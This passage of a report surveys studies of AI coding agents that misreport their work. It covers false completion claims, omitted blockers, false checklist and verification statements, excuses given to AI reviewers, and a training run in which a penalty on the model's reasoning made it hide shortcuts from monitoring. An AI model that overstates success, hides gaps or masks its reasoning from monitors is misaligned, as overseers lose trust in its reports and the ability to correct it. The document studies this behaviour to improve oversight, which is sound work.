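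At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37.24% of the total. Of those reports, 100 contained at least two unfaithful claims and 57 contained at least three.

"Unfaithful" is a broader category than "overclaim." It includes any claim that the agent's records contradict or that goes beyond what they establish. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that was supposed to load it, then assured the user that the program would start without hanging. The test had passed, but it couldn't support that assurance, and the program hung on the user's next attempt. The researchers left claims undecided when evidence was missing but kept all 435 reports in the total, so the true share could be higher.

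To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted them into four categories, and a few claims belong to more than one:

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a limit on search results and told the user to refresh and see every serious security finding, but the page still asked for only 100. |
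| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported 14 pending items. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent said that a program never prints its closing message in a trial run, and the user produced a trial run that had printed it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check described an older version. |

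In one case from the largest category, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user complained. The routine discarded every block of database commands that started with a comment, and all of them did, so the calls the agent had added executed no commands.

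Here the agent treated a completed step as proof of the final result, which happened in 56 of the 339 claims. In 110 claims, an agent said everything was complete or correct when some required part wasn't. In another 71, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle, as the migration with the composite key did.

The 69.3% may exaggerate how common overstated success is relative to other false claims, because the set includes only claims that someone challenged. People easily notice a feature that doesn't work, but they may never challenge a wrong explanation of why something broke.

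### The cost of a challenged claim

After a user challenged a claim, sorting it out took a median of three further user turns and 5.57 minutes. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases ran long. A tenth of all cases took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover only the time when the agent was responding or running tools. Yang and colleagues excluded the gaps before each user message, when the user was presumably reading, testing or doing something else, so users could have spent considerably more time than the figure shows. Not all of that time is due to the false report, because the follow-up includes finishing and repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even if the agent had reported the work's status accurately from the start.

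The figure also leaves out the rework discovery time, during which other people or agents may already have built on the faulty work.

In these exchanges, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions. Broken software can annoy people even when an agent describes it honestly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false claim.

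### What developers complain about

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues published a much larger study, of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They combined SWE-chat with a bigger collection of chat histories that developers had exported with another tool and put in public repositories. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to search each session for episodes in which the agent departed from the developer's instructions or intentions and the developer objected. A second pass removed almost half of these episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes by hand and judged 93% to be genuine.

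Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. It was the third most common problem, after breaking a developer's explicit rule (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could have several problems. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken a rule, typically by saying it had met a condition when it hadn't.

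Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of their objections. The growing share shows only that agents improved faster in other respects, not that they made more false reports. Suppose developers object 100 times in 1,000 messages, 20 times because of a false report, and later object 60 times in the same number of messages, 15 times because of a false report. The share rises from 20% to 25% even though false reports have become rarer.

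Even the growth in the share is uncertain. It is statistically significant across all sessions, but not within code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Inaccurate reports make up 26.66% of objections on the command line and 20.36% in editors, and command-line sessions became more common late in the period. Some of the apparent growth may therefore reflect developers' shift to the command line.

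The larger problem for a manager is that this method finds a false report only if the developer noticed it and complained in the chat. It misses cases where the developer believed the report or fixed the code without complaining. Managers therefore can't tell from the number of complaints how much undiscovered rework remained.

### Reports that admit failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) provides some evidence on whether an agent's bad news is more reliable than its good news. The benchmark gives coding agents a written requirement for building or improving another agent, then tests the result on cases the builder hasn't seen.

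The researchers collected 61 final reports from tasks that involved either creating an agent from scratch or improving an existing agent's score. They compared each report with the builder's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. These records contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which the builder claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 in which it admitted partial completion or failure.

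One of the nine false reports came from Qwen3.6, which had built an agent for web research. Qwen3.6 called the agent complete and validated, and said that all the agent's citations resolved. One round of feedback earlier, an AI judge had given the agent 5 out of 100 on both test cases and reported no matching citations. In four of the six false reports about newly created agents, the builder said that code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version of that code.

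Twenty-one reports are too few to show that admissions of failure are always accurate. Even if records contradicted one admission in eight, a sample of this size could contain no contradicted admissions. An agent that admits failure also tends to claim less, which leaves less for its records to contradict. Still, it makes sense that admissions of failure would be more reliable than claims of success, and this fits OverclaimBench, where the errors that mattered made the work look more complete than it was.

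In this audit, Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if it conflicted with what the builder had done or been told. A later failure on unseen cases wasn't enough. Only three of the 50 attempts to create an agent produced one that scored above 50 out of 100 on the unseen cases, but 23 of the final reports said the work was complete. At least 20 of those 23 reports therefore accompanied an agent that scored 50 or less, yet Wang and colleagues judged only six of the 23 to be false. Most of the gap between claimed and actual completion came from builders whose reports matched their records but whose agents didn't work well.

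The benchmark also includes tasks that involve adding features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 attempts that delivered something, the modified agent made a false claim when the researchers ran it, reporting an outcome that its own logs or files contradicted. An agent that overclaims can therefore deliver a product that also overclaims to its users.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Each of these headline figures is a share of something different:

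| Study | Headline figure | Share of what? | What counts as a false report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | File reviews that left at least one file unread | A claim to have read everything, or silence about the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled work reports | At least one claim that the records contradict or don't support |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | An inaccurate account of the work that the developer challenged |
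| Wang and colleagues | 9 of 61 (15%) | Final reports on building or improving an agent | A claim of completion that the records contradict |

The 80.4% excludes every review in which the agent opened all the files. Across all runs, 55% of reports were misleading, which is a fairer comparison with the 37.24%. The two figures still measure different things, because OverclaimBench checks a single kind of claim on deliberately demanding tasks, while Yang and colleagues checked all the claims in reports on whatever developers happened to be doing.

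The 22.58% figure differs most from the others because its denominator counts neither reports nor tasks. If agents stopped breaking developers' rules and nothing else changed, the figure would rise even though work reports were as accurate as before.

The 37.24% figure comes closest to measuring how often an ordinary work report contains something false, because it is based on real work and doesn't depend on a user having complained. But it doesn't distinguish a miscounted to-do list from a feature that doesn't work. None of the four figures can be used in the formula for the progress gap, which requires the amount of faulty work, not the number of reports that misdescribe it.

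The two studies of real sessions also share data, so they support each other less than two independent studies would. Yang and colleagues sampled their 435 reports from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and took the claims for their four categories from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat, and the other collection doesn't record which model a developer used. The developers all chose to make their sessions public, so they were probably early adopters, and private company projects are missing. The results of Smyth and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are valuable partly because they come from other tasks and a wider range of models.

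### What AI companies measure themselves

AI companies publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before or around its release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work.

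Rates of misleading reports can be much lower in other tests than in OverclaimBench. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's June 2026 card, quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 75% of its incomplete reviews. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests use different tasks and denominators, but a manager can't assume that a low rate in one setting will hold in another.

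Newer models aren't always more honest either. Anthropic says its later model Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complies when system prompts (the standing instructions from whoever deploys a model) ask it to assert things it knows are false. This is a different failing from the overclaiming in OverclaimBench, which nobody asked the agents to do.

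OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behavior in a section called "Blocker Deception". A manager who reads a report that leaves out the obstacle doesn't learn that part of the task is unfinished.

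*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers also complained of tasks ending prematurely, and that OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements to the models. These are anecdotes, and a task that ends too early doesn't always come with a false report. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions it found in its own tests. The same model may therefore report obstacles more fully in one product than in another.

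## Why do people and agents report unfinished work as finished?

Cooper's engineers believed the progress they reported. In other projects, people know about faults but don't report them. Researchers have studied why since the late 1990s, and some of the reasons have counterparts in how companies train agents.

### The liars' club

At a major defense contractor, the leaders of a project's teams met every week in what was known as "the liars' club". Each leader hid that their part was late and hoped someone else would have to admit a problem first. Once someone did, the schedule would slip for everyone, and the others could catch up without blame. *The Liar's Club* (2003), Ford and Sterman's companion to their study of the 90% syndrome, examines why people hide such problems and how this affects a project.

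If a team hides a fault, the task still counts as done, so the team may meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, and the people waiting for its output have no reason to complain. The team can also spread the repairs over a longer period, and if another team delays the project in the meantime, nobody may ever notice the repairs. Managers whose progress looks adequate are more likely to keep their jobs. Design engineers at one electronics company put off revealing problems because each one meant time-consuming paperwork. A manager at a carmaker described the rule there as "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution".

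Ford and Sterman compare the leaders' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In this standard problem from game theory, each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do it. Here, the leaders "cooperate" with each other by hiding problems from management:

| | The others keep quiet | The others reveal this leader's problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps quiet** | Small gain: the schedule stands and nobody takes the blame | Large loss: management blames this leader for the delay |
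| **Leader reveals the others' problems** | Large gain: the schedule slips and the leader can fix their own problems unnoticed | Large loss: the schedule slips and management blames everyone |

If the leaders met only once, each would do best to expose the others, assuming that taking the blame alone is worse than sharing it. (Ford and Sterman describe both losses only as large.) But the leaders see each other constantly and expect to work together on later projects, so anyone who exposes a colleague can expect retaliation. Repeated contact therefore encourages them to cooperate by keeping quiet. Most research on the prisoner's dilemma treats cooperation as a good result, but here it hurts the project because management doesn't learn about the problems.

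A leader could also admit their own problem, but they would risk being blamed for delaying the whole project. A manager at one carmaker said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

To estimate the damage concealment does, Ford and Sterman added it to their model of the Python chip project. When a simulated team finds faulty tasks, it approves a set fraction of them and passes those on unrepaired. The team makes no more faults than before, and the final test phase finds and reports every fault that testing can reveal.

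| | No concealment | Full concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Total work, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors remaining at release, as a share of scope | under 1% | 6.8% |
| Completion | about week 62 | week 77 |

With full concealment, progress looked faster for most of the original 39-week schedule. Then testing exposed the hidden faults, and the reported share of finished work fell for ten weeks. Total effort rose because people had built more on each fault before it was found. Even thorough testing missed some errors, because a chip can match its specification when the specification is wrong.

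Concealment caused only part of the delay, since the simulated project finished about 23 weeks late even when nobody hid anything. Increasing the overlap between the project's phases by 50% saved almost 30 weeks without concealment, but only 11 weeks with full concealment.

The actual Python project probably fell between these extremes. Ford and Sterman estimated that its teams hid half of the faults they found, and their fieldwork suggested that people in other projects often hide more. But nobody counted the hidden faults. The model also takes the fraction of faults hidden as an input, so it can show how hiding faults affects a project but not whether the prisoner's dilemma explains why people hide them.

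### How often do people slant their reports?

It's hard to tell from a wrong status report whether its author lied. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002) distinguishes error, a manager's honest misjudgment of a project's status, from bias, the slant a manager adds when reporting it. If a project is 60% complete, but its manager believes it is 70% complete and reports 80%, the report contains ten points of error and ten of bias. In the paper's probabilistic model, error and bias together can make the reported status very different from the true one, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the bias.

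Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, studied how common such slanting is, using a sample of 56 project managers. According to the summary of that study in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), managers of high-risk projects slant their reports 60% of the time and are twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. About 40% of the reports would therefore be too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a simulation model and the opinions of managers and risk experts, not from comparing reports with the projects themselves.

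According to Keil and colleagues, surveys have also found that people misreport more if they have higher career aspirations or are more willing to take risks. In *Biased project status reports*, Anandasivam and Premm (2009) surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies. Those on projects that were large, important or lacking in controls were more likely to slant their reports.

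Keil and colleagues found that auditing the reports can make the problem worse. They interviewed 95 people about nine IT projects in one US state, where an independent board reviewed major projects and could cut off their funding. In some of the projects, the team thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, so it became defensive in its reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the team even more defensive.

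These interviews can't show how often audits backfire, and the board sponsored the research. The interviews also don't necessarily contradict the survey's finding about controls. A control that makes a project's status easy to verify may discourage slanting, while an auditor who demands more explanations may give a nervous team more chances to slant.

### Agents that try to look successful

In his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described a similar tendency in agents to make their work look successful, possibly at the expense of the work itself. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking." His evidence comes mostly from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

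In one case, Greenblatt wanted Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could switch to another task while waiting for something, and to make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote a plan that covered these changes and included testing. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The agent didn't make the program interruptible or test anything. It reported this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it acknowledged that it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of the job, again without mentioning the rest.

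Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script produced errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem when he tried to use the machines.

He also asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its output. The parts that agents skipped were typically the harder ones, whose results were hard to check with a program. Their reports often listed many things they had done, sometimes with checkmarks, which implied that the whole task was complete.

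Greenblatt saw these problems mainly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks that a program can't easily check. He often lets agents run unsupervised for a long time on tasks near the limit of their abilities, which he says makes the problems more common and more visible. He expects far fewer when a developer works closely with an agent on typical software tasks. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. His account is one experienced user's impression and doesn't estimate how often agents in general do this.

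### How training could reward silence

Greenblatt mainly blames reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a program can check the answers thoroughly, the score mostly reflects whether the work is right. But a person or another model grading a research project or a long report can't fully check the work, so an agent can also raise its score by making the work look better.

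A simplified example shows how this could teach an agent to leave things out. Suppose a task has one hard part. The grader gives 1 point if the work looks complete and 0 if it notices a gap. An agent that attempts the hard part succeeds with probability s, and any failure is obvious. If the agent skips that part without saying so, the grader notices with probability d. The average scores are:

- attempt the hard part: s
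- skip it and say nothing: 1 − d
- skip it and admit it: 0

If s is 0.6 and d is 0.2, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average and a silent omission earns 0.8. An admission earns nothing, although it would be the most useful of the three to a manager who can't see the gap. Training would then make silent omissions more common, even if nobody wanted that and the model didn't intend to deceive anyone. On a task that a program checks thoroughly, d is close to 1, so a silent omission earns almost nothing.

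Actual grading schemes may give partial credit, which would reduce the points lost by admitting a gap. Staying silent would still score better on average whenever an admission loses more points than the average penalty for an undeclared gap.

Greenblatt suspects the cause is a mixture of habits that scored well in training and carried over into ordinary use. He doesn't think the agents have a coherent plan to deceive or are sabotaging the work. He infers this from how already trained models behave, and didn't experiment on Anthropic's training.

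Experiments with other models make the inference more plausible. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat reliably when trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The habit carried over to some other tests, including one that measures whether a model cheats at chess, but not to others, and the models sometimes failed to take obvious shortcuts. Rewarding bad habits can therefore produce them in new situations, but this experiment was about cheating on tasks, which can happen separately from misreporting.

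Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the problem would be greatly reduced or at least no longer a main obstacle to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both estimates apply to tasks about as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the earlier models. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He also thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the results.

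The evidence since then is mixed. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But three Claude models released after Greenblatt's essay still gave misleading reports on most of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Neither result settles whether his predictions are correct, because cheating is only one of the behaviors he described and OverclaimBench's tasks differ from his.

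### Other possible causes

An agent may call unfinished work finished because it can't tell the difference. Greenblatt often couldn't determine whether the cause was a lack of ability or a bad habit. In one case, agents built test questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of an intermediate step. When he asked the agent to show him some of the data, it displayed a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problems. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

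The agent was therefore able to recognize the flaw, but it may not have looked for one until he asked. Admitting a gap when questioned doesn't necessarily mean an agent was hiding it. However, Greenblatt found that agents sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one, and one agent repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there wasn't any.

Agents may also stop early because they are running out of room, though that wouldn't explain why they don't say so. Opus 4.5 could take in 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and it often stopped just before it reached that limit. When an agent reaches the limit, the surrounding software may cut it off or compress the earlier part of the session. Either can spoil the work, so a model trained under those conditions might learn to wrap up early. But Greenblatt also saw Opus 4.6, which has a limit of a million tokens,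 stop early at roughly 500,000 to 700,000.

Sometimes the tools give an agent the wrong impression. In the asynchronous conversion, the existing tests passed because they ran the old code, which the agent hadn't changed. In one of the sessions Yang and colleagues examined, a database routine discarded the commands it was supposed to run. An agent that relies on such signals makes an honest mistake, although it should have checked what actually ran. The script for the new computers, by contrast, reported its errors clearly, and the agent left them out of its report.

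The mistake can also come from a subagent, if the main agent passes on the subagent's summary without checking it. Greenblatt often saw agents get a key point wrong, apparently because another agent's output had misled them. This explains how a false claim reaches the manager, but not why the subagent made it.

More than one of these causes can be at work in the same session. Each would leave different evidence:

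| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Limited ability | Agents also underrate finished work, and still miss the gap when someone asks about it |
| Running out of room | False completions cluster near the limit and become rarer when agents have more room |
| Misleading tools | The transcript contains only signs of success, and clear error messages prevent the false reports |
| Unverified subagents | The false claim first appears in a subagent's summary, and the main agent corrects it if it inspects the files |
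| Rewards for looking finished | Gaps are concentrated where graders can't easily see them, and different grading in training changes how often agents hide them |

The direction of the errors suggests that lack of ability isn't the whole explanation. If agents were just bad at judging their work, they should sometimes underrate it, but Greenblatt virtually never saw one express doubt about something it had done. When agents did report failure, they often blamed something outside their control or declared a difficult goal impossible without good reason. Even this kind of understatement gives the agent an excuse to stop. But Greenblatt was looking for overselling, so he may have been less likely to notice good work that an agent had described too modestly.

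The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, changing only how much credit each gets for admitting gaps in its work. If the copy that got more credit admitted more gaps on new tasks, the grading would be the likely cause. AI companies are best placed to run this test because they control the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Using such a method to study false reports of completion could replace some of the guesswork about why finished models make them.

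### A training run that punished the admission

A Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) came close to this test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in this run a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a good score without doing the task properly.

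Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The first figure alone could easily have passed for an improvement. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

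If those signs rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. It would have left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the later 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the model's wording would have wrongly concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

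Google also looked at a comparable run in which grading did not use the model's reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first one. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The drop was also in the model's reasoning, whereas managers usually read its work report. Still, the result shows that training can make a model less open about a behavior without making the behavior rarer. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

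### What people and agents have in common

Team leaders in the liars' club know about the faults they hide, but if they admit them when management asks, they risk being blamed for the delay and hurting their careers. An agent has no career to protect, and colleagues can't punish it on the next project, which may be why agents often admit problems when asked directly. Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. In another case, an agent combined several solutions to a problem without clearly telling him that one of them cheated, but said so immediately when he asked.

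Direct questions don't always work, however. In one of Greenblatt's systems, an agent could stop only after stating that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes said this when it was plainly false. Others told AI reviewers that they had left work undone because of "time constraints" that didn't exist. They were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something was missing.

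People and agents are both rewarded according to how complete their work looks. The team leader keeps a job or a good reputation, and the model's training reinforces whatever the grader scored highly. Ford and Sterman recommend rewarding people who disclose problems early and making faults harder to hide. They cite Boeing, whose computer-aided design system showed when two of an aircraft's systems needed the same space, which made it harder for engineers to conceal the conflict.

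The same two remedies would work in the grading example. Graders could give credit for admitted gaps, or check the work closely enough to catch most unreported ones. Punishing bad news carries a similar risk with agents and people, since the model in Google's training run mentioned fewer of its shortcuts, and some of the audited teams wrote more defensive reports.

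## What does faster production by agents do to hidden rework?

Agents could widen the progress gap even if they reported their work with perfect accuracy. In the rework cycle, production adds to undiscovered rework, and only discovery reduces it. Agents that do five times as much work per week at the same quality add hidden faults five times as fast. Unless people or tools also find faults faster, more will still be hidden when the project looks nearly finished.

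### The same project at two speeds

The equations from the earlier model of a stall illustrate how large this effect could be. The inputs in this example are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to a project run by agents.

Take 100 tasks, a work quality of 0.7 and a discovery time of ten weeks. The team executes p tasks a week at a constant pace for as long as it has open tasks. After t weeks:

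- work really done: D = 0.7pt
- undiscovered rework: U = 3p × (1 − e^(−t/10)), where e is about 2.718

The second line solves the earlier equation for U, starting from zero.

At five tasks a week, D is 3.5t and U is 15(1 − e^(−t/10)). They add up to 90 after 21.9 weeks, when D is 77 and U is 13. At 25 tasks a week, D is 17.5t and U is 75(1 − e^(−t/10)). These add up to 90 after 3.8 weeks, when D is 66 and U is 24. Both teams report 90%, but the faster team has really done 11 percentage points less.

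Both teams produce faulty work at the same rate, but people have less time to find the fast team's faults. By the time the slow team reports 90% progress, it has produced about 33 pieces of faulty work, and people have found 20 of them over 22 weeks. At the same point, the fast team has produced about 28, and people have found fewer than five. As production gets even faster, the number found before the team reports 90% approaches zero. Real progress then approaches 63%, 27 points below reported progress, because 30% of the 90 tasks reported as done are faulty.

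If the fast team instead takes one week on average to find a fault, U becomes 7.5(1 − e^(−t)). The team then reports that 90% of the work is done after 4.7 weeks, when 83% really is. The table adds a slow team with the same discovery time and shows the week in which each team has really done 95% of the work.

| Tasks per week | Discovery time | Real progress at 90% reported | Progress gap (points) | 95% really done |
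|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 weeks | 76.7% | 13.3 | week 39 |
| 25 | 10 weeks | 66.3% | 23.7 | week 28 |
| 5 | 1 week | 88.5% | 1.5 | week 27 |
| 25 | 1 week | 82.6% | 7.4 | week 6 |

The comparison assumes that speed changes nothing else. If the agents also worked at a quality of about 0.83, the fast team's gap would return to 13 points even if discovery took ten weeks.

The assumption that discovery time stays fixed is the more debatable one, because the gap depends on how long faults stay hidden relative to the length of the project. If production became five times faster and discovery time fell from ten weeks to two, the gap would not change. Some ways of finding faults can speed up like this, but a fault in a month-end billing run may stay hidden until the end of the month, however quickly an agent wrote the code.

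### What happens to the forecast

Suppose each manager waits until the team reports 25%, then forecasts when it will reach 95% by assuming the same rate will continue. With a ten-week discovery time, the slow team reports 25% in a little over five weeks, so its manager expects 95% around week 20, but it takes 39 weeks. The fast team reports 25% after one week, so its manager expects 95% before the end of week four, but it takes 28 weeks. The slow team's forecast is too short by a factor of about two, and the fast team's by a factor of about seven.

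Like the team in the earlier example, the fast team spends most of its time waiting for faults to appear. It runs out of open tasks early in week five, with 26 faulty tasks still hidden. Even if the team repairs each fault as soon as it appears, undiscovered rework then shrinks by only q/T, or about 7%, a week, and takes more than 23 weeks to fall from 26 tasks to five.

Faster production can't do much about this. If agents could execute all 100 tasks instantly, 30 would be faulty, and the project would still need almost 26 weeks to get down to five faulty tasks. In the table, making production five times faster saves 11 weeks, while keeping the old pace and finding faults in one week instead of ten saves 12.

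Fast repairs also make the stall harder to see. In the classic 90% syndrome, reported progress gets stuck. Here agents close each reopened task almost at once, so reported progress stays close to 100% from the fifth week on, while real progress climbs slowly from 74%. The chart would show a finished project, and the only sign of trouble would be the bugs people kept finding.

### How much can people review?

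Human review is one of the main ways to find faults early, and people don't read code any faster when an agent wrote it. According to figures from an older study of code review that Herbold (2026) uses in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, a person needs 32 to 48 minutes to review a feature of about 107 lines. At the faster rate, a full-time developer who did nothing else could review about 75 features a week. Herbold estimates that one agent could write 178 in the same working hours.

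Herbold assumes, with little data to go on, that developers spend two and a half hours a week supervising each agent. If the agent runs at full speed, that is about 50 seconds per feature, which may be enough to answer the agent's questions but not to read its code. Even with so little time for each, supervising 16 agents would fill a 40-hour week, or up to 27 agents if good documentation reduced the time needed.

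*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers say happens when the review queue gets too long. The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used language models to extract claims from a sample of 3,100, and built a theory of 26 factors from those claims, largely by hand. In this theory, a higher review load makes reviews shallower and reduces reviewers' motivation. Clean, idiomatic code also makes reviewers less careful, and agents tend to produce such code whether or not it works. These are practitioners' claims, and the researchers present the theory as something for others to test.

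Their own GitHub data only partly fit this picture. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. But reviewers were often not independent. Only the developer who had started the agent examined the code in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while only the developer who had written the code examined it in 21.5% of human-written ones. The data also don't distinguish skimming from reading every line, so the higher review rate doesn't show that reviews stayed as thorough.

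### When targets follow apparent speed

High apparent speed may also weaken review through the decisions that managers base on it. The hypothesis is a loop:

1. Agents make the project look fast.
2. The manager raises targets or promises an earlier date.
3. The team saves time by reviewing less.
4. People find fewer faults, so the project looks even faster.

In the model, two teams both execute 25 tasks a week. One has a discovery time of one week, and the other has let it grow to ten weeks. After three weeks, the first team reports 60% progress and the second reports 72%, although real progress is 52.5% for both. A manager who compared the two charts would conclude that the team with the weaker review was doing better, even before counting the hours it saved on review.

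The third step has some support. The engineers Ford and Sterman interviewed said that checking suffers under tight deadlines, and the developers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say much the same happens when review queues are long. The second step is plausible but depends on the manager, and nobody has measured the whole loop in teams that use agents.

Hidden faults eventually surface, and a manager who connects them with the skipped reviews can stop the cycle by lowering the targets again. But the delay before faults surface makes this connection hard to see. If the discovery time is ten weeks, the team may have met two more rounds of higher targets before most of the first round's faults appear.

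*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) suggests where the loop might break. It models how shortcuts make business processes run by agents, such as accounts payable, harder to change later. The part of this liability that a team creates itself grows with the product of three things: the pressure to make changes, the share of changes made through shortcuts, and the weakness of the team's controls. Because these are multiplied, pressure adds nothing to this liability if the team takes no shortcuts. That is an assumption of the model, but a reasonable one here too. Higher targets add hidden rework through the third step only if the team is allowed to meet them by cutting review.

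Many teams could test the hypothesis with records they already have. If the loop is real, review time per change should fall after targets rise, and the number of faults found after release should increase some weeks later.

### Faults that spread into later work

The example so far leaves out how faults spread into dependent work, which matters for agents because they often build on their own code.

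In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving agents the same development work in two versions. They reconstructed 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality, from the histories of seven open-source projects. In the isolated version, the agent starts every milestone from the project's correct code. In the continuous version, it starts from the code it has produced so far, and each milestone becomes available only after the agent has submitted the ones it depends on.

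A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. Recall is the share of tests for the new functionality that the agent passes. Precision is, roughly, the share of changed test results that are improvements rather than breakages. An agent that passes eight of ten new tests but breaks eight old ones scores about 64%.

Agents scored over 80% on milestones when each one started from sound code. When they had to build on their own earlier code, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and no model fully completed more than 13.37% of its milestones. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Since agents can do most of the milestones in isolation, the drop comes mainly from the state of the code they wrote earlier.

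As the scores fell, recall kept growing almost in a straight line over the course of a project, while precision levelled off early. Agents kept delivering new features at a steady rate as breakages piled up in the old ones. The project would have looked healthy throughout to anyone who tracked progress by counting delivered features.

The score overstates the number of separate mistakes, because one unrepaired fault can cause test failures at successive milestones. The models also date from early 2026. They received no results from the hidden tests, whereas users of a real product would have complained about at least some of the failures.

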